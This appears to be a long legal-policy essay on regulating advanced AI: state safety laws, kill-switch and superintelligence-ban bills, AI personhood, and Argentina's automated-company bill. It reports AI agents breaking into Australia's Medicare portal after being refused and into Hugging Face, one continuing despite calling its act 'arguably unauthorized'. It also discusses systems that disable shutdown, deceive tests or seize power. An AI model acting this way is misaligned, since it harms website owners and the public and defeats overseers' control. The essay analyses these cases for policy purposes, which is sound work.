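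Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. In California, Governor Newsom has signed an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

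A shutdown order, like an injunction, is useless once a system has disabled its shutdown switch or copied itself elsewhere. The duty to maintain the switch is more useful because it applies before anything goes wrong. A stricter rule would require the developer to prove to an inspector that it could shut the system down before running it. If a superintelligence cannot be controlled, no developer of one could honestly pass this test, and the rule would effectively be a ban. Developers of open-weight models would also struggle to pass, since they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

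### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that aimed to block state AI safety laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override a state law, as can a federal agency that Congress has authorized to do so.

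The Federal Communications Commission asked in 2025 whether it could preempt state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

Congress's decisions will probably matter more. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Representative Lori Trahan, who worked on the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is rewriting that bill and may go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Illinois could then keep its audits even if Congress required something weaker. The new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that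 help build their successors.

Developers reasonably object to following fifty different state laws, but the first three are very similar, so the burden is modest so far. The three states have also prepared for a federal law by letting developers follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's own. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if the substitute also requires independent audits.

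SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, an exception that has attracted less notice. A federal agency could therefore free a developer from some of its duties in California through a contract to buy AI models, without a vote in Congress.

### Paper rules and systems that nobody understands

The most serious objection to these laws is that a written plan cannot make a system safe. Developers don't fully understand how their models reach decisions, so a safety plan may describe precautions that don't work. Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complied with the law and followed its plan, so a developer that faithfully carries out a poor plan should pass. There may also be few people able to do these audits. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety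 researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the developers.

The objection is right about what an audit can certify, but many failures are human, and finding them does not require understanding a model. At OpenAI, staff who investigated an alert did not pass their findings to the people who decided to restart the tests. An auditor could have discovered this by reading messages and interviewing employees.

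The rule against misleading statements is also useful. A developer has to explain how it manages the risk of a model that evades oversight. If its own experts believe that nobody could control the system it is building, publishing a plan that says otherwise would be legally risky, because the law excuses a false statement only if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Admitting the problem publicly would not solve it, but it would give legislators a reason to act.

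Documentation requirements are weakest against a system that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards. The AI Act's testing duty has the same weakness, although the Commission can demand access to a model and have its own experts evaluate it. More testing by different people makes deception harder, but it cannot prove that a system far more capable than its testers is safe.

### Laws that the companies helped to shape

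The companies have had a large influence on these laws. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter of a bill on frontier models, apparently SB 53. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' common approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Anthropic is now offering Congress its own draft. According to the text of SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly requires them to do what they said they were doing.

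Companies can properly support regulation, and they know things about their models that legislators don't. The industry was also divided over the bill. The same analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, as opponents, and says that others opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. OpenAI's position has also changed. Engadget says that the company opposed the bill in 2024, but legislators introduced SB 53 only in January 2025. The 2024 bill was SB 1047, an earlier and stricter proposal that Newsom vetoed.

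A company can usually drop a voluntary promise quietly, but the state laws require it to publish any important change to its safety plan within 30 days and justify it. It can still weaken the plan, because none of the states sets a minimum standard for what the plan must achieve. The companies' influence matters most in deciding that standard. A legislature that wanted to reduce that influence could keep the reporting rules and let an independent agency decide which precautions are good enough.

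The legislators who wrote the three laws have doubts about relying on them. On 4 September 2026, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading developers to negotiate a safety pact among themselves. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. The first audits under Didech's law, for example, are not due until 2028.

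### Models below the threshold

Computing power is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. It would then fall outside the state laws but still be just above the EU threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

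The case for a threshold based on training computation is that people can apply it. Nobody can measure in advance how capable a model will be, but a company can estimate the computation before training starts, and an inspector can compare that estimate with the number of chips used and how long they ran. The threshold also spares universities and small firms the cost of complying.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU's rules are more flexible because the Commission can change the computing threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

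Anthropic has proposed a rule that could cover an AI developer with no sales. According to Baker Botts, the policy framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would apply to a company that trains very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A company trying to build a superintelligence would probably pass the spending threshold well before it had any customers.

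Lower thresholds would still leave out the freight broker. All four sets of duties apply to companies that train or substantially modify a model, or put one on the market. None of them requires a business that only rents an agent and gives it a password to test the agent, monitor it or report what it does.

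## Australia's Medicare breach and Argentina's company without people

OpenAI has offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States, so American courts can reach it. A court may have nobody to reach if the developer is in another country, a stranger is running an open-weight model, or the agent belongs to a company with no people in it.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation.

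According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got the Medicare portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor.

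| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in while reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in |
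| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from the break-in to OpenAI's email to the government. OpenAI says in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* that it spent about the last month of that time "validating and investigating the facts". The government then took nine days to tell the prime minister, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened the delay before the email but not the one after it.

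The Medicare break-in is closer to the freight broker's case than the Hugging Face attack is. The agents in the July attack were taking a hacking test, whereas the Medicare agent was looking up statistics and broke in when it was refused. OpenAI has known about the break-in since August and other developers since September, so none of them can now plausibly call such behaviour unforeseeable. The broker has a better excuse than the developers, because the Medicare agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have.

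On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee on AI. He had flown in from the United States, and the committee could not have forced him to attend. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he admitted the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

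### Whether Australian law reaches OpenAI

Under Australia's Criminal Code, anyone who causes unauthorised access to restricted data can go to prison for up to two years. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend", so a prosecutor would have much the same difficulty proving intent as under the US hacking statute.

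The Australian code makes it easier to prove that a company had a guilty state of mind. A court can find intent or knowledge if the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access by agents in late May, three weeks before the Medicare break-in. But one ignored warning is weak evidence of a company's culture. The prosecutor would also have to show that an employee or another representative of OpenAI caused the access, and a court might not accept that starting a research task was enough.

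Australia would find it harder to collect a penalty from a foreign company than to bring a charge. The hacking offences cover acts abroad that have results in Australia, although the Attorney-General must consent before anyone prosecutes a foreign company for conduct entirely overseas. If an Australian court fined OpenAI, American courts would probably not help collect the money, because they often enforce foreign awards of compensation but not foreign fines. Australia would have to rely on OpenAI's Australian assets and its wish to keep doing business in the country. OpenAI has an Australian team and would probably pay, but a developer with no staff or customers in Australia could ignore the fine.

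Nobody has tested any of this. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, but Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, says this is unclear. The government had OpenAI's written account and could have made a report itself, so the lack of a prosecution is weak evidence of how far Australian law extends.

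### Australia's planned rules

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review he had ordered in September. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes. The government plans a dedicated regulator with what Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) calls "significant penalties". A bill is expected to reach parliament in early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

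Arab 48 lists six duties for developers of advanced models:

- protect models during development and operation;
- identify and manage severe risks;
- allow independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish a safety framework;
- keep up with standards as they change.

HeadTopics adds that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report promptly. This concession is sensible because the victim may never notice the break-in.

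Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Australia has had a similar offence for bribery since 2024. A company commits a crime if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecutor does not have to show that anyone in charge knew. Under a similar offence for AI, OpenAI would have to prove that its precautions were adequate. According to HeadTopics, Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

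The plan's success may depend on whom it covers. Arab 48 describes duties for companies that want to operate advanced AI in Australia, but a California company was running the Medicare agent in an internal evaluation. If the duties apply only to products on sale in Australia, they won't cover another case like it. Parliament could instead require any developer that sells in Australia to report break-ins by all its agents, including those it never releases. It still couldn't enforce this against a developer that sells nothing there.

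### An open-weight model and a stranger

Suppose the agent that wrecked the warehouse firm's servers ran on an open-weight model, and whoever sent it had hidden their identity. In the United States, the firm could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order internet companies to identify him. That fails if the companies kept no records, or if the trail leads to a country that will not help. The only party the firm can find may then be the company that published the model.

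A publisher can answer for what it did up to release, including what it chose to test, which safeguards it added, how it described the model to the public, and its decision to publish. It cannot reasonably answer for failing to switch off the stranger's copy or notice what he did with it, because it gave up both abilities when it published the weights. A court could order the publisher and other sites to remove the model, but copies on private machines would remain.

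The stranger's crime would not necessarily free the publisher from liability. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a careless defendant can be liable for another person's crime if the danger of such a crime was what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the locks broken in a building with frequent burglaries can be liable along with the burglar. The warehouse firm would argue that publishing a model able to break into computers, without first checking for that ability, was careless in the same way.

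However, the firm would have trouble showing which model the agent used, because the stranger has the logs. The publisher could also argue that the stranger would have done the same damage with a rival's model. A court would weigh the danger against the benefits of open models, which researchers can inspect and small firms can use without depending on a few large suppliers.

Safeguards are a poor defence if anyone can remove them cheaply. Researchers undid Meta's safety training for about $200, so a careful publisher has to test how a model behaves with its safeguards removed. Publishing the model is reasonable if it can do little harm in that state. If it can help someone make a weapon, the publisher should not rely on tests run with the safeguards on.

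European law leaves much of this responsibility with the original publisher. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, as a rough rule, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A $200 modification uses far less than that. The person who removes the safeguards may still commit a crime by using the modified model, but does not take on a provider's duties to test and report.

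A stranger who wants to run a very large open-weight model also needs powerful hardware. If he rents it, the cloud provider can check his identity and cut him off, so once the model is published, it makes more sense to regulate the provider than the publisher. If he runs the model on his own computer, the authorities have to find him. Regulators can therefore reliably control a small but dangerous open-weight model only before it is published.

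### Argentina's bill

The stranger is hard to find but is still a person. President Javier Milei of Argentina, by contrast, has proposed what he calls "non-human corporations". He submitted the legislation in May 2026, and it went to the Senate, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). It is part of a wider rewrite of Argentina's company law, which dates from 1972.

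Milei's own description was more radical than the bill. In the *Financial Times* he described firms that employ nobody and leave decisions to software or robots, even in situations that no one could predict. tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?* repeats press reports that such a company would need no human owners, directors or employees. But CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, which interviewed a co-author of the bill, reports these terms:

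- An "automated company" must have a human administrator to oversee its operations.
- A company's administrators may use AI to make decisions, but must still supervise the outcome.
- The company is liable for damage that its AI or algorithms cause.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Under those terms, the warehouse firm might do better suing an Argentine automated company than an ordinary one, because the promoter's own money would be at stake as well as the company's, while investors in an ordinary company lose only what they put in.

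The bill's weakness is that the people it requires may serve in name only. A founder could pay somebody with no assets to serve as promoter, leaving nothing to collect despite the promoter's unlimited liability. One administrator might also nominally supervise a thousand companies without understanding any of them. Argentina could reduce both problems by requiring insurance and limiting how many companies one person may oversee.

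Milei argues that legal personhood would let the state tax, supervise, punish and even close companies run by AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that nobody can frighten an AI system with prison, according to tportal. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a *Financial Times* column reprinted in The Irish Times, similarly argues that criminal chief executives can go to prison but there is no obvious equivalent for AI. This objection is strong against the company Milei described in his article but weaker against the bill, which keeps a human administrator whom a court could punish for failing to supervise.

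The proposal was still a bill in late September, when experts interviewed for ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void. Supporters think it could attract business. Yonathan Arbel, who earlier wrote with Tokson and Lin about regulating AI as a whole, told CNA that Argentina could gain a "huge competitive advantage". He also suggested giving AI agents a digital identity to use with people and companies. That would help the warehouse firm find out whose agent had wrecked its servers, as long as the agent used its real identity.

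### Software in charge of an ordinary company

Some lawyers think that a company without people is already possible in the United States. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, set out the method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible kind of business whose owners are called members. The method has four steps:

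1. A person registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The member transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. The member resigns, and the company has no members left.

The company is already a legal person, and the program's decisions become the company's decisions. So in practice the program can own property, make contracts and sue without becoming a legal person itself.

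The last step is the doubtful one, because under the model statute that many US states have followed, an LLC must close after 90 days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override that rule. Critics doubt that a court would read the statute in a way its drafters never intended, or would treat an agreement with nobody left on either side as binding. A founder could try to avoid the problem by setting up two LLCs and making each the only member of the other, though it is uncertain whether a court would tolerate this. A program that runs a company through an obedient human member would not depend on any new legal argument.

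In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that governments could do little to stop it. A company can quickly move its registration to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for registration fees, so a ban in one place sends companies elsewhere. Governments also often don't know who controls the companies they register. The United States began collecting that information in 2024, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

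LoPucki expected companies run by software to do best in crime, where not fearing punishment helps most. A fine deters a human owner who wants the money for something else, but it deters a program only if losing the money would hinder the program's goal and the program predicts that it will be caught. Prison cannot deter it, and closing the company may have little effect if copies of the program run twenty others.

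But a court can disable a company that it cannot deter. It can freeze the company's bank account, seize its property and order a cloud provider to stop renting it servers. These measures work on a company that relies on banks and rented servers, but not on one that holds cryptocurrency under its own control and runs on stolen computing power. Such a company gains little from being registered.

A founder who resigns remains liable for wrongs they committed before leaving. Giving money and a legal identity to an agent that nobody will supervise may itself be negligent. A company without people therefore usually has at least one former member whom its victims can sue, if they can find the founder and the founder can pay.

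### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also covers animals, objects and features of the environment. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

These statutes prevent courts in those states from holding an AI system itself liable for damages. They probably do not stop Bayern's method, because the LLC is the legal person and the program only makes the LLC's decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors, officers or managers. It would also make owners or users responsible for harm the system causes.

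Even a law like Ohio's could not prevent a human director from approving whatever a program proposed. To prevent that, a legislature would have to require directors to understand and check the decisions they sign, and hold them liable if they don't. Argentina's bill, which both supporters and critics describe as a step towards AI personhood, contains a version of that duty.

### Making the AI system a legal person

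Some scholars would put duties on AI systems themselves. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, opposes doing this through personhood. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he argues that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person but none has to, and that for now all should refrain. Legal persons need not be intelligent, since a river in New Zealand and temples in India already qualify. He objects that companies could use an AI system's personhood to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for a crash, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

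A legislature could require the developer to set aside money for each system. Chesterman mentions that some writers look to Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but could run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. People who dealt with the slave could usually claim against the master up to the value of the fund. A modern fund could pay victims even if the AI system ignored every order, as long as a bank held the money and obeyed the court. But if the fund also capped the developer's liability, the developer would gain from keeping it small. Chesterman prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and financial security for possible harm, all of which leave the duty with people.

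Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, shows that personhood can be partial. A newborn can own property but cannot make a contract. A legislature could likewise give an AI system some legal duties without deciding that it is conscious or morally responsible. Fourie thinks this may be worth considering when nobody can trace a system's actions back to a particular human, and cites the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. These are weak examples because in both cases it is clear which company built and ran the agents, and California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

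Legal personhood would allow an AI system to be a defendant, but it would give courts no new power over the system. If the system could ignore a court, a judgment against it would achieve nothing unless humans controlled its money or hardware. Chesterman suggests that the question of legal recognition might eventually become whether AI systems "will recognize us".

### Making the AI system obey the law

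Another approach is to build AI systems that obey the law without any threat of punishment. Noam Kolt, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives a reason to do this whether or not AI systems are legal persons. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt imagines a founder who hands a start-up's work to AI agents. One collects data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third writes optimistic forecasts for investors. The agents might breach a website's terms, infringe a patent and mislead an investor without being told to break the law. Kolt calls them de facto subjects of law because their actions either comply with the law or break it.

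*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design agents to refuse to break a wide range of laws, even when their users order them to. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would carry out any crime their owner wanted. The law could place duties directly on an agent without giving it any rights or making it a legal person. Courts would still act against humans, and the state could forbid people to deploy an agent in important roles until they had shown that it obeys the law.

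The recent break-ins show why building agents that obey the law is attractive and why it is hard. An agent that obeyed the law would have stopped when the Medicare portal blocked it. But one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face described its own conduct as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, so knowing the rule is not enough. The developer has to make the agent act on what it knows, and check that it does so when it thinks nobody is testing it.

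Law is also less certain than a computer rule. A federal judge found strong evidence that Perplexity's shopping assistant had broken the law by entering Amazon's store, but an appeals court disagreed. An agent therefore needs instructions for doubtful cases, such as asking a human or choosing the more cautious reading. It also needs to know whose law applies. The Medicare agent's maker, for example, was in California, while the portal belonged to Australia. A very capable agent might also find ways to do great harm that no legislature had thought to forbid.

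Of the proposals to put duties on AI systems, only this one could work on a system that no court can punish, because the system would be designed to obey. But it depends on the developer's ability to direct the system. If the uncontrollability claim is true, nobody can reliably give a superintelligence any goal, including the goal of obeying the law. A rule that forbids deployment without proof of obedience would still bind the developer and would keep such a system out of use.

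Kolt also warns that AI agents will use contracts and courts to pursue their goals, and will increasingly help to write, interpret and enforce the law. A system that drafts statutes for busy legislators could propose rules that suit its goals and then obey them, so it would not need to defy a court. Kolt expects humans and AI to reshape the law together, and hopes that people will keep their power to decide. They would be more likely to keep it if legislatures did not let AI systems help write the rules about AI systems.

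### Giving the AI system something to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems rights instead of duties in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They start with an AI system whose goals differ from those of humans. Under present law, people can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, and it owns nothing. If it gets the chance to take power, it has little reason not to, because people may shut it down if it waits. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to shut it down first. Both sides would do better in peace, but neither can safely trust the other.

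Salib and Goldstein would change this by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and go to court. A system could then earn what it wants by trading with people, and it would lose that income if it attacked them. These rights would also bring duties, since a system with property can pay damages to anyone it harms. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve anything.

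To illustrate the proposal with invented numbers, suppose that taking everything would be worth 100 to the system and a failed attempt would be worth nothing, because people would shut it down. If peace without rights is worth 10, the system gains by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 10%. If rights raise the value of peace to 60, it gains only when the chance is above 60%. Rights would therefore make a moderately powerful system much safer. But a system that could ignore every court, and whose chance of success was close to 100%, would still attack unless peace was worth nearly as much as taking everything.

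Defenders of the idea can appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A superintelligence might leave simpler work to people because its time was worth more elsewhere. But the principle shows only that trade is better than doing without the other party's work, not that it is better than taking the land, energy and materials the other party uses. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but most owners stopped keeping them once their work was worth less than their feed.

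The system would also have to believe that its rights were secure. A legislature that can grant property to an AI system can also take it away, and a frightened public might demand that it do so. A constitutional guarantee would be more credible, but dangerous to promise to a system that nobody fully understands.

Rights might increase the danger over time. A system that can earn money can buy computing power, hire people and pay lobbyists, and each improves its chance of taking power. In the example, a system that began with a 30% chance of taking power would keep the peace, but after some years of successful trading its chance might pass 60%. A legislature that wanted to try granting rights would have to limit from the start what an AI system could own, while people could still enforce the limit.

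## The bills to prohibit superintelligence

Some campaigners and legislators want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They reason that if humans could not control such a system, legislators have to act before it exists. In September 2026, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence.

### From an open letter to two bills

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement was an appeal, with no penalties or named enforcer.

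In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that his party's government had not delivered the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful models. He also worked with the campaign group ControlAI on an amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims the support of more than ten MPs from several parties, but the government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

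On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government declined, although Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel's was due for its second reading on 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said it was unlikely to go much further.

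In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress. The bill has some potential allies on the right. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon had already joined in opposing data centres.

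The sponsors also present the bill as a way of holding developers to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would halt development if they could not make their technology safe. Each company meant to decide for itself when to halt, but the bill would take that decision away from them.

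### What the bills would ban

The British bill defines a superintelligence by what it could do to the state. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft on which Sobel's bill is based, would ban any AI system that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes an almost identical definition from the bill as introduced. The definition does not require general intelligence, so the ban could cover a specialised hacking system that could paralyse the police but do nothing else, and it would also cover a superintelligence that obeyed its operators perfectly.

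Sanders and Casar instead compare the system with humans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their proposal of 3 September, would have banned systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some existing models arguably meet that test already. The bill they later introduced covers systems that exceed human performance "across most domains", in the wording of Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That test is narrower, but it does not specify which humans to compare the system with. AI might outperform the average person in most fields years before it met Bostrom's standard of outperforming the best experts.

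| | UK bill, in ControlAI's draft | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Banned systems | AI able to defeat or get round the UK's security forces or government | AI that exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Who must obey | Any person or organisation, including the government, for work done in the UK | Any person or entity |
| Related limits | A ban on automating AI research; compulsory precautions against dangerous skills | A pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, then a federal charter for developers and sellers |
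| Maximum for individuals | Life imprisonment | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum for companies | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus daily fines | Forced dissolution |
| Other countries | Ministers must seek a treaty | US policy would be to seek agreements, work with allies and use export controls |

For a developer with $65 billion in turnover, the British maximum would be $6.5 billion, or 6,500 times California's maximum for a single violation of its safety law. The American penalty is more drastic. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

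ControlAI's draft would also make individuals answer for a company's offence much more readily than existing law does. Anyone partly responsible for the offence would count as having committed it unless they can show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known they were taking part, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who worked on a banned training run and a director who paid for it could therefore both face life in prison.

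By early December neither country's government supported a ban. Sanders had told the Senate that AI development should be treated as a national emergency, but CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus in Congress on what a final AI law should contain. His bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

ControlAI has shared a separate American draft with congressional offices. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that this draft would prohibit superintelligence while allowing other AI development. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause all work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written its rules.

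### Miotti's argument

Miotti made the case for prohibition most fully in June 2026, in an essay for the online magazine Persuasion. His argument has six steps:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence, and some say so openly.
2. Nobody knows how to control one. Engineers train AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, so even the developers understand little of how they work. Research on control is falling further behind.
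3. An uncontrolled superintelligence could overpower governments and might kill everyone.
4. Even if one scientist found a way to control it, another company or country could build one without that protection. Only governments can prevent this.
5. Governments are able to prevent it, because training advanced AI requires scarce chips and data centres that use as much power as small cities.
6. They must act soon, because better algorithms and chips may eventually make the work too small to detect.

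The second step is easier to defend than the uncontrollability claim because it claims less. If one failure could be irreversible, Miotti can argue from the fact that nobody has shown how to avoid it, without proving that control is impossible.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the third step because they think an AI system can become far more capable without gaining power over armies or banks. If they are right, a superintelligence would be more like a dangerous chemical plant, which governments usually license and inspect rather than forbid.

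The fourth step is a better argument for regulation than for a permanent ban. If researchers found a reliable method of control, governments could require every developer to use it. The October letter allowed for this by setting conditions for lifting the prohibition.

Miotti's argument relies on the law's ordinary power over companies, their staff and their suppliers, not on making a superintelligence obey the law. Under ControlAI's British draft, major suppliers of computing power must record who uses it and, if they know, for what purpose. Inspectors can enter a developer's premises and test its models without letting the developer watch. Ministers can suspend work that may contribute to a superintelligence, and employees who report such work get protection from retaliation.

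Both bills also provide for destroying a superintelligence. This fits less well with the argument, because if nobody could control a running superintelligence, they couldn't count on destroying it either. A court could still have a model's files erased if inspectors found them before anyone ran the model, or while it was only partly trained.

### Knowing which training run is illegal

If a ban is defined by what the finished system can do, engineers can't be sure beforehand whether building it is a crime, because they learn what a model can do mainly by testing it. US courts strike down criminal statutes too vague for ordinary people to understand what they forbid, and a defendant facing 20 years in prison would argue that the phrase "most domains" is too vague.

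ControlAI's draft deals with this partly by punishing recklessness even if no superintelligence is ever built, much as the police can charge a driver with dangerous driving when he hits nobody. The prosecutor would have to prove that there was a substantial risk the work could develop a superintelligence or make one easier to develop, and that a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have gone ahead.

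To make that risk easier to prove, the draft lists four "precursor skills", each exercised without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. If a developer's work has materially improved one of them, the court presumes that the risk was substantial. If OpenAI had trained its research model in London, the attack on Hugging Face would have been good evidence that its work had materially improved the model's hacking. OpenAI could still have argued that a reasonable developer would have done the same.

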